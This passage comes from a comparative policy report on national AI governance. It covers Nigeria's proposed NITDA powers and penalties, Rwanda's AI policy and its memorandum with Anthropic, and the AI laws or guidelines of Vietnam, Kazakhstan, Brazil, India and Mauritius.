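NITDA could demand documents, carry out inspections, accredit independent auditors, and require a company to undergo an audit or impact assessment. If a system posed "imminent or serious risks", NITDA could, without a court's permission, order corrections or suspend its use. For a system like a bank's fraud detection, an order to fix the model, or to review frozen accounts within hours, would usually make more sense than suspension.

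The requirements for impact assessments are weaker than some news reports suggest. WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026) describes compulsory annual assessments for high-stakes uses in finance, public administration and surveillance. In the 2025 text, the only annual assessment is a report that the minister publishes on AI across the country. Companies have the general duty to assess impact, but they have no deadline and need not send NITDA the result unless it asks. Adetokunbo Abiola, in allAfrica, complains that Nigerian banks need not test fraud models against local patterns before using them. The bill would not impose such tests, but it would let NITDA require them.

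After an investigation, NITDA could fine a company up to ₦10 million or 2% of its Nigerian revenue in the previous year, whichever is higher. The 2% limit applies when that revenue is above ₦500 million. The dollar amounts below use Adaramola's exchange rate.

| Annual revenue from Nigeria | Largest possible fine | Share of that revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | ₦10 million ($7,300) | – |
| ₦20 million ($15,000) | ₦10 million ($7,300) | 50% |
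| ₦500 million ($370,000) | ₦10 million ($7,300) | 2% |
| ₦50 billion ($37 million) | ₦1 billion ($730,000) | 2% |

The formula would affect large companies more than the fixed fines in Kenya's bill would, but it could still ruin a very small start-up. NITDA could also order a company to compensate victims and hand over its profits from the violation, with no cap on either amount. For a large lender, those orders could cost far more than the fine. The AI chapter has no prison terms, although selling certified digital signature services without approval could bring up to three years in prison.

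The chapter has no appeal procedure. A company that loses its place in a sandbox would get written reasons and a chance to respond, but the section on fines requires neither. Companies could still go to court, because Nigeria's constitution guarantees a fair hearing.

### Reach over foreign providers

The bill covers agents "whether established in Nigeria or outside Nigeria" if people use or rely on their systems in the country. OpenAI would therefore have duties to its Nigerian users, and NITDA could ask it for documents. However, the bill has no separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the EU's requirement to assess systemic risks.

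The bill also doesn't require a foreign provider to open an office or appoint a representative in Nigeria. A developer that offered only a free chatbot and earned nothing in the country would face a maximum fine of about $7,300. NITDA would have more leverage over a company with substantial local sales, and Nigeria has already penalised Meta under other laws.

A second proposal, the Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill, is much tougher. According to Adaramola, it would require foreign digital companies to store Nigerian users' data in Nigeria and get NITDA's approval before sending any abroad. Those that train AI on Nigerian data would pay 2% of their Nigerian revenue into a national AI fund. The approval rule would conflict with the Data Protection Act, which allows some transfers without a regulator's approval. It would also give NITDA another large job.

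### Sandboxes for local companies

NITDA would have to set up regulatory sandboxes with each sector's regulators. Priority would go to Nigerian start-ups and smaller firms, companies doing research locally, and products for neglected groups or problems. For example, a start-up could test tuberculosis-screening software in a few clinics under relaxed rules for a fixed period. The start-up would still have to follow the basic rules on safety, data protection, consumer rights and national security, and report regularly on results and complaints. NITDA could later accept the trial's results as evidence that the product complies with the law.

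One condition is that participants "ensure" a test causes no material harm or financial loss to users or the public. This is unrealistic because no clinic can promise that about a new diagnostic tool, and a cautious company might stay away as a result. A duty to limit the risks and compensate anyone harmed would be easier to meet.

### Government services that already use AI

In May 2026, without waiting for the bill, the Nigerian government launched GovGuide, an AI assistant that answers questions about public services by voice or text. TechCabal's *Nigeria launches Meta-backed AI chatbot for government information access* (2026) says Meta built it. But according to FMCIDE, the communications ministry, the Nigerian company Publica AI built it on Meta's open models, including Llama, with NCAIR as a partner.

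Under the bill, Publica AI and the ministry would clearly both be agents, and Meta might be one as the maker of the underlying model. If GovGuide told a farmer that she didn't qualify for a grant when she did, each could blame the others. The duty to name a responsible person or organisation would help her.

GovGuide gives information and doesn't decide who gets a benefit, so NITDA would probably put it in a low tier. NCAIR lists two other projects that may be more sensitive, an assistant for public service delivery called Service-Wise GPT and a system that Lagos State uses for school monitoring and registration. NITDA's own AI Transformation Roadmap, which Glory Chidera Madueke describes in allAfrica, proposes generative AI for first drafts of regulations and AI agents to coordinate work between departments. NITDA would need to check those drafts closely, given South Africa's experience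 with invented references.

### The case for one lead agency

Someone who is refused a loan in Nigeria may currently have to choose whether to complain to the data protection commission, the consumer protection commission or the central bank. A lead agency for AI could give her one place to complain and give companies one set of rules. It could also bring together scarce technical staff. NITDA already exists, so the government would not have to start by recruiting a commissioner, as Kenya would, or by finding money for seven new bodies like those proposed in South Africa's draft.

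Nigeria has had trouble with overlapping digital rules before. In July 2026 the government stopped enforcing those for internet platforms until it had a single framework, according to *Nigeria pauses Internet platform rules pending unified digital policy* (Eleanya, 2026).

The bill would only partly solve this problem, because it leaves the other regulators' powers in place. At a public hearing in November 2025, a lawyer for a group of digital reporting advocates warned that parts of the bill duplicate the functions of the telecoms regulator, the data protection commission and NITDA (PRNigeria, 2025). DigiCivic raises similar concerns about conflicts between regulators. The bill requires companies to cooperate with both NITDA and the data protection commission, but doesn't say which prevails if they disagree.

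Another bill could add to the overlap. On 10 November 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would have the central bank supervise major financial technology companies more closely, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). If both bills became law, a large online lender could have to satisfy the central bank and NITDA about the same scoring model.

### Promoting AI and policing it

The main objection to NITDA is that its two roles conflict. Section 66 would make it responsible for inspections and sanctions, and also for helping developers "get new technologies to market". Many regulators are expected to encourage their industry, and a sandbox is hard to run without some enthusiasm for new products, but NITDA is more closely involved with industry than this requires. Its AI centre is a partner in GovGuide. The centre also lists a start-up fund with Google and an accelerator with Meta among the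 achievements of the strategy's first two years, and NITDA would have to police both companies.

The conflict is greatest within government. Public bodies already need NITDA's clearance for IT projects, and the bill would require its approval for large ones. NITDA would also assess each institution's progress in going digital, and could recommend corrective measures, including funding restrictions, against those that ignored its instructions. The national digital strategy would have to include plans for "progressively reducing the need for human-to-human interaction". So NITDA would press a ministry to automate its services, approve the system, and then judge whether the ministry had kept enough human oversight. If the system failed, a finding against the ministry would also reflect badly on NITDA. This is a practical concern because, by NITDA's own figures, over 56% of government IT projects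 fall short of expectations.

The minister's powers would make it harder for NITDA to act alone. He would approve the risk categories, publish the annual report and issue policy directives that NITDA must obey. These directives have to be "of a general nature", so he could not openly order NITDA to drop a case against GovGuide. He could still delay approving the risk categories, which would determine how strictly the law applied to GovGuide.

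A rival bill from 2025 would create a National AI Commission to oversee AI development. This commission could avoid NITDA's conflict of interest, as long as its members and budget were protected from the minister. But it would take years to build and, like NITDA, would need rules for dividing work with existing regulators. Adaramola expects NITDA to take the lead, with the data protection commission closely involved.

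The government is also setting up the Nigeria AI Trust, an independent body, under a presidential directive. NCAIR's April 2026 review describes the trust as established, but experts and officials were still working out its mandate in August, according to CcHUB's *Shaping the Nigeria AI Trust*. They asked, among other things, how the trust would stay financially independent and survive legally. A later president could withdraw the directive, and it is unclear whether the trust would have any power to investigate or punish.

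On balance the objection is strong, but it applies more to AI used by government than to AI used by private companies. Nigeria could keep NITDA as the lead agency for banks and employers and have another body investigate AI in public services, including NITDA's own, but the bill doesn't provide for this.

### From first reading to "a few weeks"

The bill entered the Senate in July 2024, Mondaq reports, and the ministry published a draft two weeks after the bill's first reading. A revised version went to the public hearing on 10 November 2025. In January 2026 WeeTracker expected the bill to become law by March. Channel Africa's *Nigeria moves closer to adopting binding artificial intelligence law* said only that the National Assembly would consider it by then.

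The bill had not become law by the end of March. Shuaib Salisu, who sponsors it and chairs the Senate's ICT committee, told an AI summit in Lagos in early July that it would become law "in the next few weeks". He said it was at third reading, the final stage in the Senate. THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) also quotes him describing a 78-page document with "about four or five" categories of AI. The 2025 text has 58 pages and no AI categories, so senators may already have filled one of its largest gaps.

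By 27 July the Senate had adjourned until September, according to Ogundapo (2026) in *NASS Roundup*. On 5 August Buza and Taha wrote that Nigeria had no standalone AI law and was still considering several proposals. On 30 October Abiola still described a "regulatory void". The National Assembly's online tracker doesn't show the bill's progress, because it marks every reading, even the first, as "Not Available".

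After a Senate vote, the House of Representatives would still have to pass the same text and President Bola Tinubu would have to sign it. The current National Assembly's term ends in June 2027, after a general election, and a bill unfinished by then may have to start again.

NITDA has no specific statutory powers over AI until a bill passes. It can give advice, as on 5 October 2026, when it warned organisations not to share sensitive data with public AI tools. It has also written an AI Code of Practice, which was still a draft at the end of October. If the bill passed in its 2025 form, NITDA could turn the code into binding regulations. It would have to publish them in the official gazette, but section 81 says only that it "may" ask the public for comments first.

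## How does Rwanda govern AI through policy and partnerships?

Rwanda governs AI mainly through a policy that its Cabinet approved in 2023, a general data protection law and agreements with foreign partners. As of November 2026 it had no AI statute. The Cabinet approved a National AI Agency in June 2026, mostly to speed up the use of AI, and the central bank issued AI guidelines for financial institutions the same month. The most disputed agreement is a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic that covers health, education and government software. Neither side appears to have published the text, so outsiders can't check its terms on data, audits or termination.

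### What the National AI Policy contains

Rwanda's Cabinet approved the National AI Policy on 20 April 2023, according to Access Partnership's *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy*, and allAfrica reported the public launch that June. However, one copy of the text, the ICT ministry's *The National AI Policy of Rwanda* (2022), is labelled April 2022, and the OECD's table also gives 2022. No known event matches the 2022 date, which may come from an earlier draft.

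The ICT ministry wrote the policy with the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA), which oversees telecoms, energy, water and transport. The German development agency GIZ was among the outside bodies that helped. *The National AI Policy*, in the summary from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, has six priority areas:

- skills and AI literacy
- infrastructure and computing capacity
- data
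- AI in the public sector
- AI in the private sector
- practical ethical guidelines

An implementation plan turns these into 73 numbered activities over five financial years, starting in 2023/24. Skills account for 21 of them and ethical guidelines for seven. In allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, says roughly 70% of the policy is devoted to skills. Skills make up 29% of the activities, and the share would still be below half if it included workshops and courses in other areas. But Mugisha is right that the government chose to train people before writing rules. He defends this order because a regulator who can't interpret a risk assessment can't judge whether a company has complied. The drawback is that AI systems can harm people while the regulators are still learning.

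RURA wrote the ethical guidelines. Under the plan, it promotes them, brings other regulators together to discuss versions for their sectors, starts regulatory sandboxes, holds a yearly consultation, and revises the guidelines every three years. The plan measures success by how many companies and public institutions use the guidelines. The policy doesn't ban any practices or set fines, so a clinic that ignored the guidelines would break the law only if a general statute applied.

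A Responsible AI Office inside the ICT ministry was meant to open in the first year and coordinate the policy's implementation. It would also monitor and evaluate the policy, so it would be assessing work it had coordinated itself.

The whole programme needed $76.5 million over five years. When allAfrica reported this figure in May 2023, at least $1.2 million (about 1.6%) had been funded.

### Which commitments exist in late 2026

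The ministry set up an AI office. Victor Muvunyi, a senior official there, described its work to the press, according to CoinGeek. CIPIT's *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026) also treats the office as established, but cites only the 2023 policy, which merely proposed it. The office's size and achievements are unclear, and iAfrica reports that its duties are now passing to the new National AI Agency.

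| Commitment in the 2023 policy | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI Office | Set up in the ministry; the new agency is taking over its duties |
| Support for local AI start-ups | Under way through a donor-funded AI Scaling Hub |
| AI guidelines for particular sectors | Issued for finance in June 2026 |
| Evaluation of the policy | Planned, but not done by December 2025, according to OECD's *The National AI Policy* (2025) |
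| RURA's sandboxes and yearly consultation | Unclear |
| Presidential Council on AI | Unclear |

The Cabinet approved the agency on 8 June 2026. Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister, told The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, that AI work was spread across several institutions and that none had a single mandate to drive it nationally. She said the agency should solve five problems, which were slow implementation and shortages of usable data, computing power, talent and investment. Her list did not include preventing harm, although the agency's mandate includes ethics and safety. On 27 October President Paul Kagame appointed the agency's chiefs of operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

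Mugisha thinks the mandate leans towards promotion and doubts that the agency can compel anyone to comply. Nigeria's NITDA would face a similar conflict, but it would have the power to inspect and fine.

Rwanda also has a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR), which belongs to a network created by the World Economic Forum and works under the ICT ministry. According to the World Economic Forum, the centre helped shape the AI policy. The plan also gave it much of the work on data sharing. Ingabire describes C4IR as a place to develop policy and experiment with regulation, whereas the agency will deploy AI on a large scale.

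The division is less clear in practice, because C4IR hosts the AI Scaling Hub, which helps develop AI products for health, education and farming. The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda’s AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* reports that the Gates Foundation first committed $7.5 million over three years. By October 2025 the hub's funding had risen to about 25 billion Rwandan francs (roughly $17 million), about a fifth of the whole policy's expected cost. The hub's director has since become the agency's chief of operations.

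### Binding rules, present and planned

Rwanda's strongest general protection is its 2021 data protection law, which applies to public bodies as well as companies and is enforced by the National Cyber Security Authority. Organisations must store personal data in Rwanda unless they have a certificate from the authority to store it abroad. A hospital that wanted to send identifiable patient records to a model on foreign servers would need a lawful ground for using the records this way, and permission for any storage abroad. The law does not require anyone to test whether the model gives good medical advice.

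Regulation has gone further in finance. On 4 June 2026 the National Bank of Rwanda issued guidelines that tell financial institutions to keep an inventory of their AI systems, check their data and models, and monitor whether performance deteriorates. According to RegAlert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2026), they must also carry out an impact assessment before deploying a high-risk system. A bank would thus have to assess a credit-scoring model before using it on customers. Guidelines rank below a statute, but banks have good reason to follow them because they depend on the central bank for their licences. The guidelines also partly fill a gap identified in *Corporate Governance 2026*, where the lawyers Rwigamba, Mukama and colleagues (2026) warned that Rwanda had no AI legislation for finance and that accountability for automated decisions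 was uncertain.

The New Times reported that the ministry plans a wider law, a revision of the 2016 ICT law that would add ethical guidelines, transparency requirements and accountability mechanisms for AI and redefine the roles of RURA and six other bodies. Parliament does not appear to have passed the revision by late 2026. In November Mugisha still described the policy's ethical principles as commitments without statutory force, and called for a separate AI Act with duties for developers and deployers.

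Mugisha's best example is cars with self-driving hardware, which dealers already sell in Rwanda although the feature isn't certified for local roads. If an owner switched it on and hit someone, he says, it is unclear who would be liable under Rwandan law.

### What Rwanda and Anthropic have made public

The partnership began with education in November 2025, when the government, Anthropic and ALX, an African technology training company, announced a pilot of Chidi, a learning assistant built on Anthropic's Claude model. Chidi is meant to guide students with questions instead of giving them answers. Anthropic (2025) said that up to 2,000 teachers and a group of civil servants would take an AI course, and that those who finished would get a year's access to Claude.

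Under the partnership that Rwanda's Ministry of Education describes in *ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative*, Anthropic covers the cost of running the models, ALX provides the training, and the government gives policy guidance and access to schools but makes no financial commitment. A working group of all three partners would record lessons from the pilot "to inform Rwanda’s national AI policy in education". Teachers' experience is useful evidence for such a policy, but the working group also gives two companies a part in shaping rules for a market they sell in.

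On 17 February 2026 the government and Anthropic announced the broader memorandum. Their accounts largely agree.

| Area | Anthropic's account | The ICT ministry's account |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Support for eliminating cervical cancer and reducing malaria and maternal deaths | The same, plus deaths of newborns |
| Government software | Claude and Claude Code (a programming tool) for developers, with training and API credits | Access to Anthropic's tools, with training and technical support |
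| Education | 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators, AI training for public servants, and a learning assistant in eight African countries | The same activities, without the numbers |

Anthropic (2026) called its agreement with Rwanda its first government memorandum in Africa to cover several sectors. The ministry stressed "strong country ownership" in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI for health*.

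Neither announcement links to the memorandum, and several things that matter to patients, teachers and taxpayers are not public:

- **Data:** which records Anthropic's systems may process, where they are stored, how long Anthropic keeps them and whether it may train models on them.
- **Audit:** whether the government or an independent expert can test the systems, see logs or investigate a mistake.
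- **Exit:** what happens when the credits run out, the price changes, Anthropic retires a model or either side ends the partnership.

Data terms can differ even within the programme. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans, including Claude Pro, whether it could train on their conversations, but the change did not apply to business customers or API use. So unless Rwanda negotiated its own terms, pupils' essays that a teacher pasted into Claude could have different protection from data that a ministry's software sent through the API.

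### The dispute over dependence

The main criticism came from Javaid Iqbal Sofi (2026), a policy researcher at Virginia Tech. He argues in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda’s Government* that a private company is becoming essential to sensitive public services before anyone has defined its obligations. He calls the memorandum non-binding, which is plausible because most such memoranda are, but he doesn't show the text. He worries that Rwanda could grow dependent on Anthropic anyway, and that nobody would be clearly accountable if the company changed its prices, data practices or models.

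How dependent the government becomes on Anthropic will be determined by what it builds. If a developer uses Claude Code to write a program for renewing driving licences, the finished program can run without Claude, and another programmer can maintain it. A program that sends every citizen's question to Claude stops working when access ends, and moving it to another model means testing the answers again. Chidi depends on Claude in this second way. The published accounts don't show which kind of program the ministries are building, so the word "backbone" goes beyond the evidence. So does Sofi's statement that the health ministry is designing its workflows around Anthropic's model, for which he gives no source.

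Rwanda has other suppliers. In July 2026, allAfrica reported on Horizon 1000, a $50 million health initiative from the Gates Foundation and OpenAI. A second company is an alternative only if the government can move its data and software between the two.

Rwanda risks losing AI services if a foreign supplier fails or a foreign government cuts off access. In 2023 the acting head of C4IR promoted Babyl, the Rwandan service of the British company Babylon, as an example of AI in health care. Babyl had over 2.6 million registered patients, and its call-centre nurses used an AI tool to decide what care patients needed. Babylon collapsed later that year. *US Government Orders Anthropic to Shut Off Access to Claude Fable 5* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to immediately shut off access to two of its most powerful models over national security concerns.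 It is unclear whether any Rwandan public body used either model, but a good exit plan would cover such an order as well as a commercial dispute.

Sofi compares the partnership with clinical trials, where review boards protect patients who have no say in the contract. Such review makes sense for software that helps diagnose cervical cancer, but would be excessive for a programmer using Claude Code to fix a booking form. His more practical proposals are to disclose deals in health and education, set standard terms on prices and retired models, and hold an outside review before public bodies build core services on a commercial system.

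### Does the partnership build skills and serve health goals?

Ingabire says the aim is to deploy AI across the country while keeping it suited to local needs. Elizabeth Kelly, who runs the Anthropic team responsible for the partnership, says the company is investing in training so that teachers, health workers and public servants can use AI "safely and independently". Sofi expects benefits and calls Rwanda's approach a calculated bet.

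The case for skills is better supported, because the partners have published the number of teachers involved, a course and a list of tools. Early figures on Chidi are limited. The education ministry counted more than 1,100 conversations within two days, while Anthropic gave the same number for the two weeks since the tool's release. Anthropic also said that nine in ten users had a positive experience, but this doesn't show that they learned more. Joseph Nsengimana, the education minister, promised to judge the pilot on "measurable improvements". According to *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership* (Whitehead, 2026), the partners had reported first-year results by 30 November 2026. The most informative result would be a comparison between pupils whose teachers had the tools and similar pupils whose teachers didn't.

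Learning to use Claude also doesn't make someone able to replace it. Carl Mabuka wrote in allAfrica in June 2026 that he had looked for someone in Kigali to adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, the national language, and found two people, both fully booked for the year. This is one person's experience, but UNDP's *Assessing Rwanda’s Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation* (2026) also lists a small pool of advanced AI talent among the country's main constraints, along with high computing costs. The training will reduce dependence if it produces engineers who can compare models and move a service between them, but it could increase dependence if it only produces confident Claude users.

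The case for the partnership's health work is much weaker so far. Rwanda wants to eliminate cervical cancer by 2027, three years ahead of WHO's timetable, according to Sofi, which will take vaccines, screening and treatment. AI might help to plan screening or find women who missed a follow-up appointment. But neither Anthropic nor the government has named a tool, a number of clinics or a target for the partnership, so nobody can yet tell whether it contributes to the goal.

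### What central control gains and costs

Rwanda's government is highly centralised. Official results gave Kagame 99% of the vote in 2024, and his party dominates parliament. Decisions that need approval only from the president and Cabinet can move quickly. Kagame appointed senior staff to the AI agency less than five months after the Cabinet approved it, while Kenya's proposed AI commissioner still existed only in a Senate bill. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation could also deal with one ministry that spoke for the government.

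Central control has so far produced partnerships and an agency much faster than enforceable legal duties. The government proposed the previous ICT law in 2008, but it was not approved until 2016. A ministry official blamed the delay on extensive consultations and promised a streamlined process for the revision, involving a task force, industry experts, start-ups and the public.

The drawback is that people outside the government have fewer chances to find mistakes. Senators did question a minister of state about AI in October 2025, and The New Times published Mugisha's call for enforceable rules. But South African journalists could find the invented references in their government's draft AI policy because the draft was public, and Rwandan journalists can't check the Anthropic memorandum in the same way. Free tools add to the problem because a ministry that pays nothing may not need a tender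 or a budget vote, either of which could prompt questions about the terms.

The government is aware that a country can become only a market for AI. In September 2026 Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva proposed three questions for judging whether a country takes part in the AI economy or only buys from it (Whitehead (2026), in *'A Market, Not a Participant'*). Publishing the memorandum, its data terms and a plan for replacing Claude would help Rwandans judge this for themselves. It would cause little delay, since the agreement is already in force and runs until early 2029.

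## What have other countries without frontier developers done?

Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed comprehensive AI statutes in late 2025. Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill a year earlier, but there is no sign that the lower house had voted on it by early December 2026. India chose to rely on guidelines and existing law, while Mauritius licenses one narrow use of AI in finance. Vietnam is the most useful comparison for African governments, because it legislated within months and then had to build the system that its law relies on. Some of its deadlines came before companies had the rules and the website they needed. It is too early to tell whether the law protects people or deters investors.

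| Country | Legal form | Risk classes | Main enforcer | Hold on foreign providers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Statute, in force since March 2026 | High, medium, low; some acts prohibited | Ministry of Science and Technology | Local contact for high-risk systems, and a local presence or representative for some | Set by decree |
| Kazakhstan | Statute, in force since January 2026 | High, medium, minimal; some uses banned | AI ministry | Unclear | Administrative fines |
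| Brazil | Bill, in the lower house since March 2025 | Excessive (banned), high, other | Data protection authority, with sector regulators | Fines based on revenue in Brazil | Up to 2% of that revenue, capped at R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation |
| India | Guidelines of November 2025, plus existing law | None | Existing regulators | Platform and privacy law | Those in existing law |
| Mauritius | Financial rules of 2021, plus privacy law | None | Financial regulator and data protection office | Licence for automated investment advice | Those in existing law |

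The entries for Brazil describe the Senate's text, which the lower house may change.

### How Vietnam's law works

Vietnam put AI rules into a broader technology statute in mid-2025. Less than three months later, it was rushing through a draft law to replace them, according to Le and Do of the law firm BMVN International. The National Assembly passed the new law on 10 December 2025 with nearly 91% of 434 lawmakers in favour, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties*. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia traces many of the new law's concepts to the EU AI Act in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*.

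VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's English translation of the law, sorts AI systems into three risk classes. High-risk systems could significantly harm life, health, legal rights, or national or public interests. Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate people because they don't realise they are dealing with AI, which would include many chatbots. All other systems are low risk.

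An American company that wanted to sell high-risk diagnostic software to a hospital in Hanoi would have to:

1. Classify the software itself and prepare a file to support the classification.
2. Notify the science ministry through a national AI portal before anyone uses the software.
3. Pass a conformity assessment. The company can do this itself unless the software is on a list that requires certification by an approved outside body.
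4. Name a legal contact in Vietnam. If the software needs outside certification, the company must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.
5. Manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and design the software so that people can oversee it.

The hospital takes over the company's classification. It has to use the software for its intended purpose, keep data secure and make sure staff can intervene. This is clearer than Kenya's bill, which didn't divide the duties between supplier and hospital.

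If a high-risk system harms a patient even though everyone followed the rules, the hospital must compensate the patient and can then try to recover the money from the supplier. This applies unless the patient caused the harm deliberately or it resulted from an emergency or an event outside anyone's control. The rule gives patients one obvious party to claim from, which is much of what South Africa's proposed superfund was meant to achieve, without requiring the state to finance a fund. The hospital carries the risk that a foreign supplier refuses to reimburse it, so the local representative matters to the hospital as well as to the ministry.

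The law partly protects foreign companies' secrets. They must explain a system's purpose, main types of input data and risk controls, but the explanation need not include source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters. But officials can demand technical files, logs and training data during an inspection. The law doesn't specify how an inspector would get training data from a company that keeps all of it abroad.

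Unlike the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law has no special duties for general-purpose models. It mentions them only in provisions on building Vietnamese models. A frontier developer still counts as a developer under the law if its model is part of a system in Vietnam. After a serious incident, it would have to fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities.

Vietnam's prohibitions are weaker than Europe's in some respects and broader in others. Vietnam bans harmful deception and the exploitation of vulnerable people, but it has no specific ban on social scoring or on live facial recognition by police. The law does not cover AI used solely for defence or national security. It also prohibits false content that could seriously harm national security, public order or "social safety". Prosecutors could use this ban against scammers, but the government of a one-party state could also use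 it against its critics.

### When the deadlines came before the rules

Vietnam's law left much of the detail to the government, as the Kenyan and Nigerian bills do. The main decree took effect on 1 May 2026, two months after the law. According to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026), it has 46 articles, and its topics include risk classification, labelling, incidents and a three-level regulatory sandbox.

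The first deadline was 30 June. By then, anyone already running an AI system covered by the transition rules had to submit a notice and a compliance plan on the national portal, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. But the science ministry didn't officially open the portal until 28 August, according to *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026) in the government's newspaper, Báo Chính phủ. Unless the ministry accepted notices some other way before then, companies had no means of meeting the deadline.

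The list of high-risk systems was late too. Báo Chính phủ's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026) announced it on 2 July, two days after the deadline for compliance plans, so some companies would have had to write one without knowing whether their product was listed. The list contains 46 systems, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems*. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it took effect on 15 August, five and a half months after the law did.

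Penalties are the least settled part of the law. MLex reported that lawmakers removed fines based on a company's revenue before passing it and left administrative sanctions to the government. In November 2026 the government announced that breaking the rules on the digital technology industry would carry fines of up to 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million dong (under $8,000) for organisations, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). The fines apply from 22 December, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026).

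It is unclear whether these fines apply to violations of the AI law, which replaced the AI rules in the digital technology statute. If they do, the largest fine would roughly equal the ₦10 million that Nigeria's bill sets for companies with little or no Nigerian revenue. The power to suspend or recall a system would be a much stronger threat to a company with many Vietnamese customers.

Penalties for misuse of personal data and for cybersecurity offences came sooner, taking effect on 19 August, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree* (2026). Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026) reported that a draft in May had proposed tougher action against people who use AI to make and spread false content. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, wrote that proposal, so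 it has a large part in governing AI even though the science ministry leads on the AI law. No penalty under the AI law itself appears to be public so far.

### Kazakhstan and Brazil

Kazakhstan moved about as fast as Vietnam. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed its AI law on 17 November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law also has three risk classes, bans practices such as social scoring and manipulation, and makes providers label AI-generated content. The government had created a ministry for AI and digital development only two months before the signing. The ministry both promotes and supervises AI, the same conflict that critics see in Nigeria's NITDA. Little is publicly known about how the law has worked in practice, including whether the ministry has acted against a foreign provider.

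Brazil has taken much longer. Its Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024, a year before Vietnam's vote, after senators proposed almost 200 amendments. According to Brasil de Fato (2024), the bill classifies systems by their effect on human life and fundamental rights. It would ban systems of "excessive" risk and set heavier duties for high-risk ones.

The Senate's text would make the data protection authority the coordinator of a national system in which sector regulators keep responsibility for their own fields. For example, the central bank could oversee credit models, while the data protection authority would set common rules and cover areas without a regulator. The bill would build on a body that already enforces a privacy law against foreign companies, whereas South Africa's draft policy proposed a new AI authority.

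That system needs a second law to create it. An opinion piece in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026), a São Paulo business newspaper, reported in May that a companion bill from the government would do this. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can introduce bills that create federal bodies, which probably explains why the Senate couldn't settle the matter alone. The piece also warned that the main bill might undermine the legal certainty it is meant to provide.

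The bill reached the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. A special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September, which the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) analysed. Congresso em Foco noted that such committees usually have 40 sittings of the Chamber to finish, though they can get more time.

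In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because the text was still being drafted and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). His caution makes sense, because the Senate has the final word on any changes the Chamber makes. In November the bill was still in the Chamber. It would require AI developers to pay the owners of copyrighted work (Caldero 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*), so publishers and technology companies have a lot of money at stake. Kenya's bill has no such provision.

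While the main bill waits, deputies are working on narrower ones:

- The Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on consumers' rights in June 2026. It would require human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).
- The same committee approved a bill that would apply the data rules in Brazil's main internet law to AI systems, as described in Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*.
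- In early December the full Chamber passed a bill that could put Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special competition rules. It now goes to the Senate, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026).

The first of these would fill a gap in Brazil's privacy law, which lets people ask for a review of a fully automated decision, such as a rejected loan, but doesn't require a human to do the review.

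### India and Mauritius

India's IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They create no legal duties and recommend against a separate AI law for now. Under the guidelines, existing regulators would apply the laws on privacy, consumer protection, online platforms and crime. A governance group would coordinate the regulators, and an AI Safety Institute would give technical advice. The guidelines also propose a database of AI incidents, which would let the government see what goes wrong before it decides what to regulate.

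India soon added binding rules to its guidance. In February 2026 the government amended its rules for online platforms to require labels on AI-generated content and the removal of unlawful material within three hours of an official order. A platform that fails to comply can lose its protection from liability for what users post. Large social media companies must also have a compliance officer who lives in India, so the government can reach foreign platforms without an AI statute. Three hours is very little time to check whether an order is justified, and a cautious platform might remove lawful satire too.

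Countries that rely on existing law instead of an AI statute get only the protections that law provides. India's 2023 privacy statute includes no right to contest a fully automated decision, so a rejected borrower in Mumbai may have a weaker claim than one in Nairobi, even though neither India nor Kenya has an AI statute. The Indian law allows fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees for serious failures to protect personal data, and it covers foreign companies that offer goods or services in India. But under rules published in November 2025, its main duties were to start only 18 months later.

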